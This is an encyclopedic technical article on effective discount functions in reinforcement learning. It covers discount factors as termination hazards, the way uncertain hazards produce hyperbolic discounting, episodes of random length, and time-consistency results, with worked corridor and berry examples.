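# Effective discount functions in reinforcement learning agents with uncertain or learned horizons

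## The discount factor and the discounting an agent's choices show

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. Rewards arrive at different times, so the designer has to decide how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. Designers usually do this with a single number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ (gamma), which multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its full value and a reward two steps away for 81 per cent. The scheme comes from economics, and *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) traces it to Paul Samuelson's discounted utility model of 1937.

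A trained agent may not discount by γ, because its task may end at an unpredictable time, it may have learned its own estimate of how long the task lasts, it may combine several horizons, or its estimates of future reward may be wrong. An observer can infer the weights the agent puts on delayed rewards from its choices, and these weights make up its effective discount function. If they differ from the powers of γ, the cause may be a changed preference, a changed belief about survival or an estimation error, and the agent's choice may be the same in all three cases.

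### A corridor with one reward

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′, and a discount factor. "Markov" means the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

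An agent is in a corridor of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. In each room, it can step forward or stay. Stepping forward out of room 4 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other action gives 0. An agent that starts in room 0 and always steps forward takes its first action at step 0 and receives the 10 at step 4.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. If the agent always steps forward, room 4 has value 10, room 3 has value 10γ, and room 0 has value 10γ⁴, which is 6.56 for γ = 0.9 and 9.61 for γ = 0.99.

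The Bellman equation links these numbers. It sets the best achievable value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the best action leads:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In room 3 with γ = 0.9, stepping forward is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and staying is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent steps forward. Learning algorithms use the same equation as a source of training targets. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action and nudges it towards the reward just received plus γ times the best current estimate for the next state. Training one estimate towards a target that contains another is known as bootstrapping.

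The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives mathematical reasons to keep γ below 1. The return of an endless task is then finite if rewards are bounded, and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation becomes a contraction. This means that applying it to two different guesses at the value function shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeating the operation therefore leads from any starting guess to the one correct solution. The guaranteed speed of convergence falls as γ rises. Cutting the initial error to 1 per cent of its size takes at most 44 rounds for γ = 0.9 and at most 459 for γ = 0.99.

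Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an endless discounted task always has an optimal policy that is stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state. With a fixed deadline and no discounting, the best action can also depend on how much time remains, so the agent may need to count steps.

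### Effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1−γ), which researchers often call the agent's effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. An agent that gave full weight to the first ten steps and none to later ones would assign the same total weight as an agent with γ = 0.9, but would distribute it very differently over time.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the ε-effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which at most a share ε of the total discount weight remains. The weight from delay k onwards is γᵏ/(1−γ), a share γᵏ of the total. The horizon is therefore the smallest whole number k with γᵏ ≤ ε, which is ln ε / ln γ rounded up.

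| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Share of weight beyond that delay | Steps holding 95% of the weight | Steps holding 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 29 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 299 | 459 |

More than a third of the total weight falls beyond the horizon given by the rule of thumb. With γ = 0.99, that horizon is 100 steps, but rewards about 300 or more steps away still carry 5 per cent of the weight.

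Leike also proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the value is divided by the total weight, cutting off the calculation at the ε-effective horizon changes the value by at most ε. This limits what rewards beyond the horizon can outweigh, but they can still affect choices. In a corridor of a thousand rooms, an agent with γ = 0.99 that computes its values exactly will still walk to the end, because no nearer reward competes with the one there.

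A discount function's horizon can also lengthen as the agent ages. Leike finds that if the reward at step t of the agent's life has weight t^−β with β > 1, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. For β = 2 and ε = 0.05, where ε is the share of the remaining weight that lies beyond the horizon, the horizon is roughly 19 times the agent's age.

### Discounting as a chance of termination

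Suppose that an agent does not discount at all, but that after every step the episode ends with probability 1−γ, whatever the state and the action. The agent collects the reward of step t only if the episode has survived t such draws, which happens with probability γᵗ. The draws are independent of everything else in the task, so the expected total is

Σ P(still running at t) × E[rₜ] = Σ γᵗ E[rₜ],

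where E[rₜ] is the expected reward at step t in the original task, without the added risk. The right-hand side is the discounted value. Since the argument holds for every policy and every starting state, the two set-ups rank all policies alike and have the same optimal ones.

In the Bellman equation, γ can likewise be read as the probability that the episode continues after each step. With probability γ the agent moves on to a state worth V(s′), and with probability 1−γ the episode ends and the future is worth 0. The expected value is therefore r + γV(s′), the same as with discounting. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the episode is still running in room 4 with probability 0.656, which gives 0.656 × 10 = 6.56, as before. Under this risk, an otherwise endless episode lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is the rule-of-thumb horizon.

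Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) state this equivalence and its conditions formally in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. The agent has to be risk-neutral, because one version of the corridor gives a reward of 10 for certain and the other gives 10 in about two runs out of three, so the two match only in expected value. The risk also has to be constant and known. In continuous time, it corresponds to a hazard rate of −ln γ, which is about 0.105 for γ = 0.9. An agent that is unsure of the hazard rate should use a different discount function, which is hyperbolic for one natural prior.

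An agent can also discount and face a risk of termination at the same time, in which case its discount factor is multiplied by its probability of surviving each step. An agent with γ = 0.99 and a 5 per cent chance of termination per step should weight a reward t steps away by (0.99 × 0.95)ᵗ = 0.9405ᵗ. An agent with γ = 0.9405 and no risk weights it the same way, as does an agent that does not discount and faces a risk of 5.95 per cent. An experimenter cannot tell these agents apart by their choices in this one environment. The experimenter would have to change the real risk, give the agents time to learn of the change, and see whose choices change.

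### Objective, training and effective discounts

People use "discount" for three different quantities and often confuse them. The *objective discount* is part of the standard used to judge the agent. The *training discount* is the γ in the learning algorithm. The *effective discount* is the weighting of future rewards that the agent's choices show.

The objective often has no discount. Van Seijen and colleagues observe that researchers score Atari agents by their undiscounted total under a five-minute time limit, but the agents learn from a discounted sum over an infinite horizon. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) cites γ = 0.99 as the most common choice in simulated robot control, for tasks that researchers score over 1,000 steps. The rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ) gives a horizon of 100 steps for this value. A reward of 1 a thousand steps away then counts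 for about 0.00004. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) has tasks of up to 2,000 steps with an undiscounted objective.

The main reason not to train on the real objective is that it works badly. Tang and colleagues report that raising γ to 0.999 rarely helps in practice, perhaps because the estimates become noisier. In the long-horizon tasks just mentioned, training with a lower γ improved the final undiscounted score in every domain. The doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that γ ought to come from the task but has become a setting that engineers tune for stability.

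A training discount that is too low can change which policy is best. Suppose room 0 of the corridor has a side door that pays 5 at once and ends the episode. Walking to the end still gives more total reward, 10 rather than 5. But an agent that maximises discounted reward walks to the end only if 10γ⁴ exceeds 5, which requires γ above about 0.84. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) calls this threshold γ_crit, the smallest training discount whose optimal policy still maximises the undiscounted total.

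Discounting can also stop an agent from ever reaching its goal, not just make it settle for a smaller prize. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes an agent that minimises cost in a row of six positions with a goal at the far end. Walking to the goal costs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on successive steps, and hanging back costs 1 per step for ever. Without discounting, the walk costs 15 and hanging back has infinite cost. At a discount factor of 0.9, the walk costs 11.4 and hanging back for ever costs 10, so the optimal agent never reaches the goal.

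A higher γ does not always bring an agent closer to an undiscounted objective. Van Seijen and colleagues built small grid tasks with a limit of 12 steps and no discounting in the score. In one of them, an agent with a high γ takes a long route to the large reward first and the small one afterwards, and time runs out before it has both. With a low γ, it goes to the small reward first and has time to collect both. In another task, wind may blow the agent into a penalty, and the best policy depends on the time left, so no stationary policy can match it, whatever the value of γ.

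The γ used to produce a policy can differ from the γ used to evaluate it, so *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) includes both in its notation. Neither γ measures what the finished agent does.

### Reading a discount function from choices

The effective discount function rests on indifference. Suppose that a reward of 1 now is worth exactly as much to the agent as a reward of R after t steps. With d(t) for the weight on a reward t steps away and d(0) = 1, indifference means 1 = R × d(t), and so

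d(t) = 1/R.

To find d(4) in the corridor, we vary the payment at the side door until the agent is equally willing to leave or to walk. For an agent that is exactly optimal for γ = 0.9, that payment is 6.56. Since 6.56 now is worth as much to the agent as 10 after four steps, d(4) = 6.56/10 = 0.656, which is 0.9⁴. The effective discount equals the training discount, as it should when the agent makes no errors and the corridor has no risk. If the two differed, d(4) would show the difference but not its cause.

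The formula assumes that twice the reward is worth twice as much to the agent. This is true by construction when R is measured in the agent's training reward, but it is an extra assumption when the offer is in money or points that the agent never trained on.

A single indifference point also does not determine the shape of the discount curve. Hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), gives the same d(4) = 0.656 as the exponential curve if k is 0.131, but at 40 steps the exponential weight is 1.5 per cent and the hyperbolic weight is 16 per cent. An experimenter therefore needs indifference points at several delays.

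Many choices would be the same under different discount factors, so an observer can't infer the discount factor from them. With the side door closed, an agent with γ = 0.5 and one with γ = 0.99 both walk straight to the end. In any room before the last, stepping forward is worth γV(next room) and staying is worth γV(this room). The next room always has the higher value because it is one step closer to the only reward. In room 4, waiting only delays the reward. The first agent values room 0 at 0.625 and the second values it at 9.61, but their moves are identical, and any other γ between 0 and 1 would produce the same moves. Fedus and colleagues make the general point that discounting affects the optimal policy only where a smaller, nearer reward competes with a larger, more distant one.

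When the door is open again at 5, the agent with γ = 0.5 leaves immediately and the agent with γ = 0.99 walks. The choice to walk implies only that γ is above 0.84. Each choice gives an inequality, so estimating γ precisely takes a series of choices.

These inferences depend on the agent having learned its task properly. Van Seijen and colleagues also tested a chain of 50 states in which always going left is optimal for every discount factor. Agents that kept a separate estimate for each state learned this at every γ. Agents that shared estimates across neighbouring states failed once γ fell below some threshold. Someone who watched only the behaviour might mistake this failure to learn for impatience.

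The observer must also know the rewards. An agent that walks past the door may discount very little, or it may value the far reward at much more than 10. Rawat and Rust describe this general difficulty in inferring preferences from behaviour, where several reward functions can explain the same choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis of this ambiguity to agents that discount hyperbolically or in other non-exponential ways. In a laboratory the experimenter usually sets the reward, which removes much of the problem.

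### Time consistency and preference reversal

An agent is time-consistent if the plan it judges best now still seems best to it when the later steps arrive, unless it has received relevant new information. A preference reversal is a switch between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one only because both have come nearer. In the standard human example, which Lattimore and Hutter give, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow.

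If an agent's one-step discount factor γ is constant, its preference between two rewards cannot reverse as both draw near. Let the smaller reward A be t steps away and the larger reward B be m steps further off. The agent prefers B if γᵗ⁺ᵐB > γᵗA. Dividing both sides by γᵗ gives γᵐB > A, so for a given γ the preference depends only on the sizes of the rewards and the gap between them. If the rewards are $100 and $110 a day apart, for example, an agent prefers the $110 when its daily γ is above about 0.909 and the $100 when γ is lower, however far away the rewards are.

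The same division works for whole plans. Viewed from the start, all rewards from step t onwards share the factor γᵗ, which is positive and so doesn't change which continuation is best.

To produce the human pattern, the one-step factor d(t+1)/d(t) has to be below 0.909 today and above it a month ahead. A hyperbolic curve with k = 0.2 per day does this, with a factor of 0.833 between today and tomorrow and 0.972 between days 30 and 31. A changing one-step factor produces reversals if the agent restarts the same curve at each time step. If the weights stay tied to calendar dates, as in Lattimore and Hutter's general theorem, they don't have to be powers of γ to avoid reversals.

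Interpreting γ as the probability of surviving each step agrees with this result. When the chance of termination is constant and known, an agent that has survived 30 steps has learned nothing new about its chance of surviving the next, so it has no reason to revise its plan. If the agent did not know the chance beforehand, surviving that long is evidence that termination is less likely than it first estimated.

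## Uncertainty about when an episode ends

An agent that faces a known, constant risk of termination should discount exponentially. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered a risk that is constant but unknown. He found that one simple assumption about this risk leads exactly to hyperbolic discounting, the pattern psychologists often find in people and animals. Other kinds of uncertainty about when an episode ends lead to other discount curves, some of which bend the opposite way.

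### From an unknown hazard to a hyperbolic curve

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the episode is still running at time t. As with a constant risk, a risk-neutral agent with no other reason to discount should weight a reward at time t by S(t). The hazard rate h(t) is the speed at which survival falls, as a proportion of the survival that remains:

h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t).

If the hazard is a known constant λ, then S′(t) = −λS(t). Since S(0) = 1, the only solution is S(t) = e^(−λt). The discount factor per step is γ = e^(−λ), so a hazard of 0.05 corresponds to γ ≈ 0.951.

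Now suppose that the agent doesn't know λ but has a prior p(λ), a probability distribution over the values that λ might take. If the hazard is λ, the episode reaches time t with probability e^(−λt). The agent's overall probability of reaching t is the average of these, weighted by the prior:

S(t) = ∫ p(λ) e^(−λt) dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity.

Sozou's prior is the exponential distribution with mean k, p(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), under which low hazards are the most likely and very high ones are rare. Putting it into the integral and merging the two exponentials gives

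S(t) = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(t + 1/k)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic discount function, and its steepness k is the mean of the agent's prior on the hazard. The integral is the Laplace transform of the prior, and different priors have different transforms, so only the exponential prior gives exactly this curve. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* notes, however, that a weighted average of exponential curves approximates a hyperbola more generally.

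Fedus and colleagues list the discount functions for point, exponential and uniform priors over the hazard rate. A point prior puts all its probability on one rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) uses the gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential. With shape α and rate β, it gives S(t) = (1 + t/β)^(−α). The table compares four priors with the same mean k, with numbers calculated for k = 0.05. The discount rate in the last column is the proportional fall in the discount function per unit of time, which here equals the hazard rate.

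| Prior on the hazard | Discount function | Weight at 10 steps | Weight at 100 steps | Discount rate at 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point, exactly k | e^(−kt) | 0.607 | 0.007 | 0.050 |
| Uniform from 0 to 2k | (1 − e^(−2kt))/(2kt) | 0.632 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Gamma with shape 2 | 1/(1 + kt/2)² | 0.640 | 0.082 | 0.014 |
| Exponential | 1/(1 + kt) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.008 |

The agent with the exponential prior gives a reward 10 steps away only a tenth more weight than the agent that knows its hazard does, but it gives a reward 100 steps away about 25 times as much. An experimenter who offered only short delays would have trouble telling the two agents apart.

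### Why the discount rate falls

If half of a thousand episodes have a hazard of 0.01 and half have a hazard of 0.09, the mean is again 0.05. After 10 steps, about 452 of the safer episodes and 203 of the riskier ones are still running. After 100 steps, about 184 of the safer ones remain, and probably none of the riskier ones. If all thousand had a hazard of 0.05, only about 7 would last that long.

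An agent that doesn't know which kind of episode it is in can do this calculation before its first step. A reward 100 steps away matters only in episodes that last that long, and nearly all of those have the low hazard. Delaying that reward by one more step therefore reduces its weight by about 1 per cent, whereas delaying an immediate reward by one step reduces its weight by nearly 5 per cent.

The same holds for any prior on a constant hazard. The discount rate at delay t is the average hazard among the episodes that last until t. Differentiating the integral for S(t) shows that this average falls at a speed equal to the variance of the hazard among those episodes. It keeps falling as long as the agent considers more than one hazard possible, and it approaches the lowest hazard that the prior allows. Uncertainty also makes the agent more patient overall, since the weight at every positive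 delay is higher than it would be if the agent knew that the hazard equaled the prior's mean.

The mechanism is familiar in labour economics. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, recalls that in aggregate data, people who have been unemployed longer are less likely to find work in the next period. Economists explained this by differences between people. Those who find work easily leave the pool first, so the average job-finding rate falls even if no individual's chances get worse.

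Halevy also gives an extreme case in which some promises of future reward are always kept and the rest never are. If a share r of promises is never kept, any delay reduces the reward's value by a fraction r, but further delay adds no risk. The discount curve drops once and then follows whatever pure time preference the person has.

He proves a more general result for time-consistent agents, whose pure time preference must be exponential. The discount rate of such an agent falls with delay if and only if the hazard rate does. The hazard rate may fall because the agent is unsure how large a constant risk is, or because the risk itself declines, as it might for a machine that mostly fails when new. Both can produce the same discount function, so observing an agent's choices at a single moment isn't enough to distinguish them.

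### Deadlines and rising hazards

An agent can also be unsure of the end time itself. Suppose it knows that the episode will end within the next T steps and regards every moment in that interval as equally likely. Then

S(t) = 1 − t/T and h(t) = 1/(T − t).

For T = 100, the hazard is 0.01 at the start, 0.02 halfway and 0.1 at step 90. The agent's discount rate grows with delay because an episode that has lasted 90 steps must end within the next 10. No prior on a constant hazard could produce this curve, since averaging over constant hazards never makes the discount rate rise with delay.

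The agent becomes less patient as both rewards move further into the future, which is the opposite of the human pattern. Given a choice between 10 points at some future step and 11 points five steps later, an agent with T = 100 prefers the 11 if the first reward is less than 45 steps away and the 10 if it is further away.

A known deadline T is the limiting case of an uncertain one. If the episode is certain to last until shortly before T and then ends at a random moment in a short window, the survival probability stays at 1 until the window and falls to 0 across it. As the window shrinks, this fall approaches a step, so rewards before the deadline have full weight and later rewards have none. In the five-room corridor with a side door that gives a reward of 5, an agent in room 0 should walk to the reward of 10 at the far end if it has time for five actions, but take the 5 if it has time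 for only four.

A hazard can be both rising and uncertain. The human risk of death rises with age after childhood, which alone would make people's discount rate rise with delay. Halevy asks whether the rate could still fall if people don't know how frail they are. In his model, a person's hazard at age t is λe^(bt), where λ is the unknown frailty and b is the speed of ageing. Uncertainty about λ tends to lower the discount rate as delay grows, while ageing tends to raise it. With an exponential prior on λ, the discount rate falls if b is smaller than the prior's mean and rises if b is larger.

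If b equals the mean, the two effects cancel exactly. When both are 0.05, the survival function is e^(−0.05t), the same as for an agent that knows it faces a constant hazard of 0.05. An observer who finds exponential discounting therefore can't conclude that the agent knows its hazard, or even that the hazard is constant.

### Episodes of random length

A designer can start from the distribution of episode lengths instead of a hazard. For example, a website visit ends when the user leaves, and the operator may know roughly how long visits last. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) show in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* that maximising undiscounted reward over episodes of random length is equivalent to maximising discounted reward over an infinite horizon.

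The proof swaps the order of two sums. Let H be the number of steps in an episode and rₕ the expected reward at step h, counting from 1. The agent's expected total is the sum over all possible lengths of P(H) × (r₁ + … + r_H). The reward r₃ appears in this sum once for every length of 3 or more, so its total weight is P(H ≥ 3). Collecting all the terms in this way gives

expected total = Σ P(H ≥ h) × rₕ.

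An undiscounting agent that is uncertain when its episode will end weights the reward at each step by the probability that the episode reaches that step. Conversely, any discount function that starts at 1, never increases, and tends to 0 is the survival function of some distribution of episode lengths. An agent with such a discount function therefore makes the same choices as an undiscounting agent with the matching belief about episode length.

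The result assumes that the episode's length doesn't depend on what the agent does and that the agent doesn't learn it during the episode. If a robot's episode ends when the robot finishes its task, different policies have different survival functions, and no single discount function fits them all. The mean length must also be finite, and, as in the constant-risk case, the expected rewards must be those of the task without the random ending.

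Mandal and colleagues use this equivalence to adapt a standard learning algorithm for episodes of fixed length, which works backwards from the last step and favours actions it has rarely tried. Their version multiplies the value of the next step not by a constant γ but by P(H ≥ h+1)/P(H ≥ h), the probability that an episode that has reached step h continues to the next. Because this factor changes from step to step, the algorithm keeps a separate table of values for each step. It stops at an effective horizon beyond which the remaining weight is negligible.

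Regret is the total reward that the learner loses compared with an optimal policy. Over n episodes with geometrically distributed lengths, which correspond to ordinary discounting, regret grows at most in proportion to √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the episode length H is instead heavy-tailed, with P(H ≥ h) = h^(−p), long episodes are much more common and the bound grows as n^(p/(2p − 1)), or n^(2/3) for p = 2. The average loss per episode shrinks towards zero in both cases, but cutting the guaranteed loss to a tenth takes about 100 times as many episodes with geometric lengths and 1,000 times as many when p = 2.

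The algorithm can also estimate the length distribution from past episodes. This leaves the bound unchanged up to logarithmic factors for geometric lengths, but raises its exponent from 2/3 to 3/4 for the heavy-tailed lengths with p = 2, once n is large enough.

The claim that regret is equivalent in the two settings holds if the policy used for comparison doesn't know each episode's length in advance. Mandal and colleagues, however, define regret under random lengths against the best policy for each episode's actual length, which no learner can know in advance. Suppose an episode lasts one or two steps with equal probability. One plan gives a reward of 0.6 at the first step only, and the other gives 0.9 at the second step only. A learner that knew the length would average 0.75, but one that doesn't can average at most 0.6. Even the best real learner therefore has a regret of 0.15 per episode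 however long it trains, although its regret in the discounted problem is zero. Expected rewards are equivalent in the two settings whichever policy is used for comparison.

In a test on Taxi, a small grid world, over 100 episodes, the algorithm did better than fixed-horizon methods in several settings and about as well as the best of them in the rest. When episode lengths were geometric with γ = 0.95, which gives an average of 20 steps, fixed-horizon learners that assumed 10, 20 or 30 steps all had higher regret than the algorithm. Using only the average length, even the correct one, therefore worked less well than using the whole distribution.

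### Weights without a finite sum

Mandal and colleagues assume a finite mean length, which rules out the hyperbolic curve because its weights, 1/(1 + kt), fall towards zero too slowly for their sum to be finite. With k = 0.05, a reward of 1 at every step is worth about 79 over the first thousand steps and about 217 over the first million. With a known hazard of 0.05, the same reward at every step is worth 20.5 in total, even if the steps never end.

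The mean length of an episode is the sum of the survival probabilities, which is infinite under Sozou's prior. Nearly every episode ends, but the prior gives so much weight to hazards close to zero that a few extremely long episodes dominate the average. The uniform prior in the table also gives an infinite mean, because its weights eventually fall in proportion to 1/t as well.

In an endless task, this can prevent the agent from ranking policies by value. A policy that earns 1 per step and one that earns 2 per step both have infinite value, even though the second is better. The ε-effective horizon is also undefined, because the total weight beyond any delay is infinite.

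Schultheis and colleagues show that under a gamma prior with shape α, bounded rewards have finite value if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, a reward that stays above some positive level has infinite value. Sozou's exponential prior is the borderline case, α = 1, so it gives such a reward infinite value. With a gamma prior of shape 2 and mean 0.05, the same endless stream of reward is worth about 40, and the discount rate still falls with delay.

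A designer can also avoid the problem by considering only tasks that end, as Fedus and colleagues do, by ruling out hazards below some small positive minimum, or by adding a little ordinary discounting. The last two make the weights fall exponentially in the long run but barely affect the curve at short delays. The choice between them matters mostly for rewards so distant that an experimenter would have little data on them.

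### Uncertainty about when the reward arrives

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, offer a different explanation, in which the agent knows the hazard but not when the reward will arrive. Their example is a blackbird waiting by a raspberry bush. A flock of crows may strip the bush at any moment, with a known constant hazard r. The berries will most likely be ripe at time T, but they may ripen earlier, with the same small probability q per unit of time throughout the wait. If the berries are worth V, the prospect is worth

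V × [ ∫ q e^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) e^(−rT) ],

with t running from 0 to T. The integral covers early ripening, and the last term covers ripening at T.

The bird could instead watch a blackberry bush, which offers a larger reward but will probably ripen later. It can't watch both. Suppose the raspberries give a reward of 10 and are due at time 10, and the blackberries give a reward of 12 and are due at time 20, with r = 0.05 and q = 0.04. At the start, the blackberries are worth 6.95 and the raspberries 6.79, so the bird chooses the blackberries. If neither fruit has ripened by time 5, the blackberries are worth 7.75 and the raspberries 8.05, so the bird should switch to the raspberries.

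Waiting brings both due dates closer, which raises the value of both kinds of berries. But the remaining chance of early ripening also shrinks, and this lowers the value of the blackberries more because they are the larger reward. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if the bird is ever indifferent between the two, it prefers the larger reward before that moment and the smaller one afterwards. Without the chance of early ripening, the bird in this example would choose the raspberries from the start and never change its mind.

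They argue that Sozou's model can't explain this kind of switch. It explains why people are more patient in a choice between distant rewards than in a choice between near ones, when they face both choices at the same time. But as time passes and the rewards remain available, a person unsure of the hazard should lower their estimate of it and become more willing to wait.

The result holds for many patterns of early arrival, but not all. If only the smaller reward could arrive early during some period, and it did not, that reward would lose value and the bird would have less reason to switch to it.

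The bird is right to switch, and if it foresaw the switch, it would not want to prevent it. Switching becomes a mistake if evolution has given the bird an urge to switch that suits typical conditions and the bird then meets a reward that never comes early. Dasgupta and Maskin apply this to experiments in which pigeons chose between a smaller, earlier portion of food and a larger, later one, each arriving at a fixed time. Many pigeons that first chose the larger portion later switched to the smaller. A large fraction of those that often switched eventually learned to peck a key that removed the option to switch. This fits the account of a misplaced urge, but a pigeon with a genuinely hyperbolic preference could also learn to remove the option.

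## Updating beliefs about the horizon, and time consistency

An agent that discounts hyperbolically because it doesn't know its hazard rate can still keep consistent preferences over time. If it treats its own survival as evidence about the hazard rate, it grows more patient and keeps to its original plan. If it instead returns to its original prior at every step, its preferences reverse. Both kinds of agent start with the same discount curve, so their first choices don't show which one will later reverse its preferences.

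### The belief after surviving s steps

Sozou's exponential prior on the hazard λ, with mean k, gives the discount function 1/(1 + kt). Suppose the episode is still running after s steps. An episode with hazard λ lasts that long with probability e^(−λs), so by Bayes' rule the agent should multiply its prior by this factor and rescale:

p(λ | survived s steps) ∝ e^(−λs) × e^(−λ/k) = e^(−λ(s + 1/k)).

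This is another exponential distribution, with mean 1/(s + 1/k) = k/(1 + ks). The agent still discounts hyperbolically, but with k/(1 + ks) in place of k. If the agent starts with k = 1, the parameter falls to 1/2 after one step, 1/11 after ten and 1/101 after a hundred.

A shorter derivation gives the same answer and works for any prior. The probability of surviving t more steps, given survival to s, is S(s + t)/S(s). For the hyperbola, this is (1 + ks)/(1 + ks + kt), which equals 1/(1 + k′t) with k′ = k/(1 + ks).

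How quickly the agent becomes patient depends on how concentrated its prior is. With a gamma prior of shape α and rate β, Schultheis and colleagues give the expected hazard after s steps as α/(β + s). If two agents have priors with mean 0.05, one with shape 1 and the other with shape 100, then after 100 steps the first expects a hazard of 0.008 and the second 0.048.

*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* uses this kind of difference to model brave and timid animals that explore an unfamiliar object while a predator may be near. The brave animals start with a flexible prior and a low expected hazard. Their visits get longer, and after ten visits their estimate of the hazard is close to zero. The timid animals start with a higher and less flexible estimate, which ten safe visits barely change. In this model, the danger rises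 during a visit and returns to its baseline when the animal goes back to its nest, but its belief about the danger carries over to the next visit.

An agent should carry its belief about the hazard into the next episode only if the hazard stays the same. If each episode has a new hazard drawn from the prior, the agent should return to the prior when a new one begins.

### The resetting agent and the updating agent

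Suppose k = 1 and the agent can choose between a reward of 1 at step 20 and a reward of 1.1 at step 21. At step 0 the smaller reward is worth 1/21, or 0.048, and the larger is worth 1.1/22, or 0.050, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. The table shows how two agents value the rewards as time passes. The resetting agent applies 1/(1 + t) at every step, with t measured from the current step, and the updating agent replaces k with k/(1 + ks) after s steps.

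| Step | Resetting agent: 1 at step 20 | Resetting agent: 1.1 at step 21 | Updating agent: 1 at step 20 | Updating agent: 1.1 at step 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 11 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.571 | 0.600 |
| 15 | 0.167 | 0.157 | 0.762 | 0.800 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 1.000 | 1.050 |

The resetting agent is indifferent between the two rewards at step 11 and prefers the smaller one after that. At step 20 it takes the reward of 1 because it values the reward of 1.1 at only 0.55. Measured with its step 0 weights, it loses about 5 per cent of the value of its plan by doing this. The updating agent values the larger reward 5 per cent above the smaller one at every step, because each step it survives raises both values by the same proportion.

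No belief about the hazard makes the resetting agent's choices correct. Past survival would be uninformative if the environment drew a new hazard from the prior at every step, but the correct discounting would then be exponential. The chance of surviving any one step would be the average of e^(−λ), which is 1/(1 + k), so the chance of surviving t steps would be 1/(1 + k)ᵗ. For k = 1, this gives γ = 0.5.

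The updating agent does become more patient as it survives. If it can have 1 immediately or 1.1 one step later, it takes the 1 at step 0 but waits for the 1.1 once it has survived more than nine steps. These choices are between different pairs of rewards, and at step 0 the agent would already have planned to make both this way.

### Which discount functions keep plans consistent

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered agents whose discounting depends only on the delay between the present and the reward. He showed that only exponential discounting guarantees consistent plans. With any other discount curve, the agent's best plan changes over time in some situations, although in many it may not.

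In discrete time, the agent initially gives the rewards at steps 1, 2, 3, … the weights d(1), d(2), d(3), …. One step later, it gives the same rewards the weights d(0), d(1), d(2), …. For its preferences among these rewards to stay the same, the second list must be a fixed multiple of the first. Then d(t + 1) = c × d(t) for every t, and so d(t) = cᵗ.

Callender (2021) describes a common view among economists, psychologists and philosophers that a rational person must discount exponentially. Strotz's result supports that view only if the discount curve has to stay the same as the person ages. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) drop this condition in *General Time Consistent Discounting*. They point out that children plan months or at most years ahead, whereas adults also think about retirement.

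Let dₛ(t) be the weight that an agent of age s gives to a reward at step t of its life. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each age s, there is a positive number αₛ such that

dₛ(t) = αₛ × d₀(t) for all t ≥ s.

At each age, the weights on all the rewards still to come equal their starting weights multiplied by one positive constant. If the weights have no finite sum, as with hyperbolic discounting, the theorem covers only environments whose distant rewards shrink enough for a best policy to exist.

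One direction of the proof follows because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

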